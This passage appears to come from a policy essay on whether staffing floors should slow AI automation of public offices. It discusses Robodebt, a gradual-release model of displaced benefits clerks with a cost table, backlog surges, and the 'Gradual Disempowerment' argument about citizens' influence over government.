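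If this argument is right, a staffing floor would add little delay, because public services would be slow to automate anyway. The American post office fits it well, since the service was still saving little from its optical readers after more than a decade. Recent advances in AI do not refute the argument, because it is about organisations, not what the technology can do.

Robodebt is a serious counterexample. Australia's government introduced it nationwide in 16 months and ignored warnings about errors. Institutions slow a technology down only if the people running them take such warnings seriously. The public can also adopt AI much faster than an office can, as the surge of AI-written claims shows. An overwhelmed office may then rush to catch up.

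### What is delay worth?

Delay can help workers if it gives them time to find other jobs. Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo model this argument in *Optimal Gradualism* (2022). In the model, a new technology makes society richer but lowers the incomes of the workers it competes with, who can move to other work only gradually. They show that taxing the technology can be worthwhile because it spreads out the losses while people move, but that the tax should fall over time and eventually disappear.

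A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose software could replace 1,000 benefits clerks, and other employers can take on only 200 of them a year. If the office dismisses everyone at once, 800 clerks are out of work in the first year, 600 in the second, 400 in the third and 200 in the fourth, which adds up to 2,000 years of lost work. If it instead releases 200 clerks a year, nobody is out of work, but taxpayers pay for those 2,000 years. With pay of £30,000 a year and software that costs £5,000 a year for each clerk it replaces:

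| | Effect of releasing clerks gradually |
|---|---|
| Wages the clerks keep | £60 million |
| Savings taxpayers give up | £50 million |
| Software costs avoided | £10 million |

Most of the money moves from taxpayers to clerks, so society gains only the £10 million saved on software. That gain disappears if faster decisions would have been worth more than that to claimants. Delay could still be justified if losing a salary does more harm than paying slightly higher taxes. But if the government can compensate the clerks directly, it can protect their incomes and still give claimants faster service.

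A permanent staffing floor fits this argument badly. A floor of 1,000 clerks would make the office replace each clerk who left for another job, so it would keep drawing people into work that software could do. The 1963 railway award came much closer to what Lehr and Restrepo recommend, because it protected the firemen already in their jobs and let each post end when its holder left.

The model also depends on clerks being able to find other work. If AI replaced clerks everywhere, other employers might hire 20 a year instead of 200, and releasing them gradually would take 50 years. It would then make more sense to pay people an income without requiring them to do unnecessary work.

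Suppose an office receives and decides 10,000 claims a year, and then its caseload rises by 55 per cent, as in the German courts. After a year it has a backlog of 5,500 claims, and a new claimant waits over six months longer than before. Software that safely handled simple claims could clear the backlog without any clerk losing a job. A staffing minimum would allow this, but a ban on transferring duties, like New York's, might prevent it.

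An office that cannot automate may try to reduce demand instead. Schmitz and colleagues found that the quickest responses to a surge in requests are often obstacles such as fees, which make services harder for some people to use. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. A rule that slowed automation without improving decisions would do the most harm to people who can't afford a fee or can't wait six months for a benefit.

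### Would protected jobs preserve people's influence?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could threaten citizens' influence over government as well as their jobs. Governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and those people can strike, refuse orders or leave. If AI did the work and AI-run companies paid most of the taxes, a government could lose much of its reason to serve them. This could happen without anyone seizing power, through steps that each look like an ordinary gain in efficiency.

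Oil-dependent countries offer a partial comparison. Many of their governments get most of their money from oil instead of taxing citizens, and political scientists have long argued that this makes them less accountable. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. Retired people also give reason to doubt that political influence depends on economic contribution, since they do little paid work but still have a lot of influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voting may not be enough if AI also shapes what voters read and carries out whatever officials decide.

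A staffing minimum alone would preserve little of this influence. Strikes are effective because the employer needs the work done, so if software could do the clerks' jobs, a strike would put little pressure on the government. The minimum also would not help keep the government dependent on taxpayers, since the government pays the clerks' wages. The clerks' union would still have members and campaign money, which might matter in elections, but a large payroll can also make employees depend on the government.

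Officials have more influence when the government can't act without them. If benefits officers must approve each debt before the government can collect it, one officer can refuse to approve an unlawful debt, and a thousand officers who refuse can stop a policy. The compliance officer who warned managers about Robodebt lacked this power, because the debts did not require an officer's approval. To preserve this influence, a law would have to protect officials' power to stop a decision and give them enough time and information to use it.

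Such a law might need far fewer people than a staffing floor. An office of 100 clerks could shrink to 20 and still provide a real check on the government if those 20 could examine doubtful cases and halt the system. Keeping all 100 would provide no check if they only approved what the software produced.
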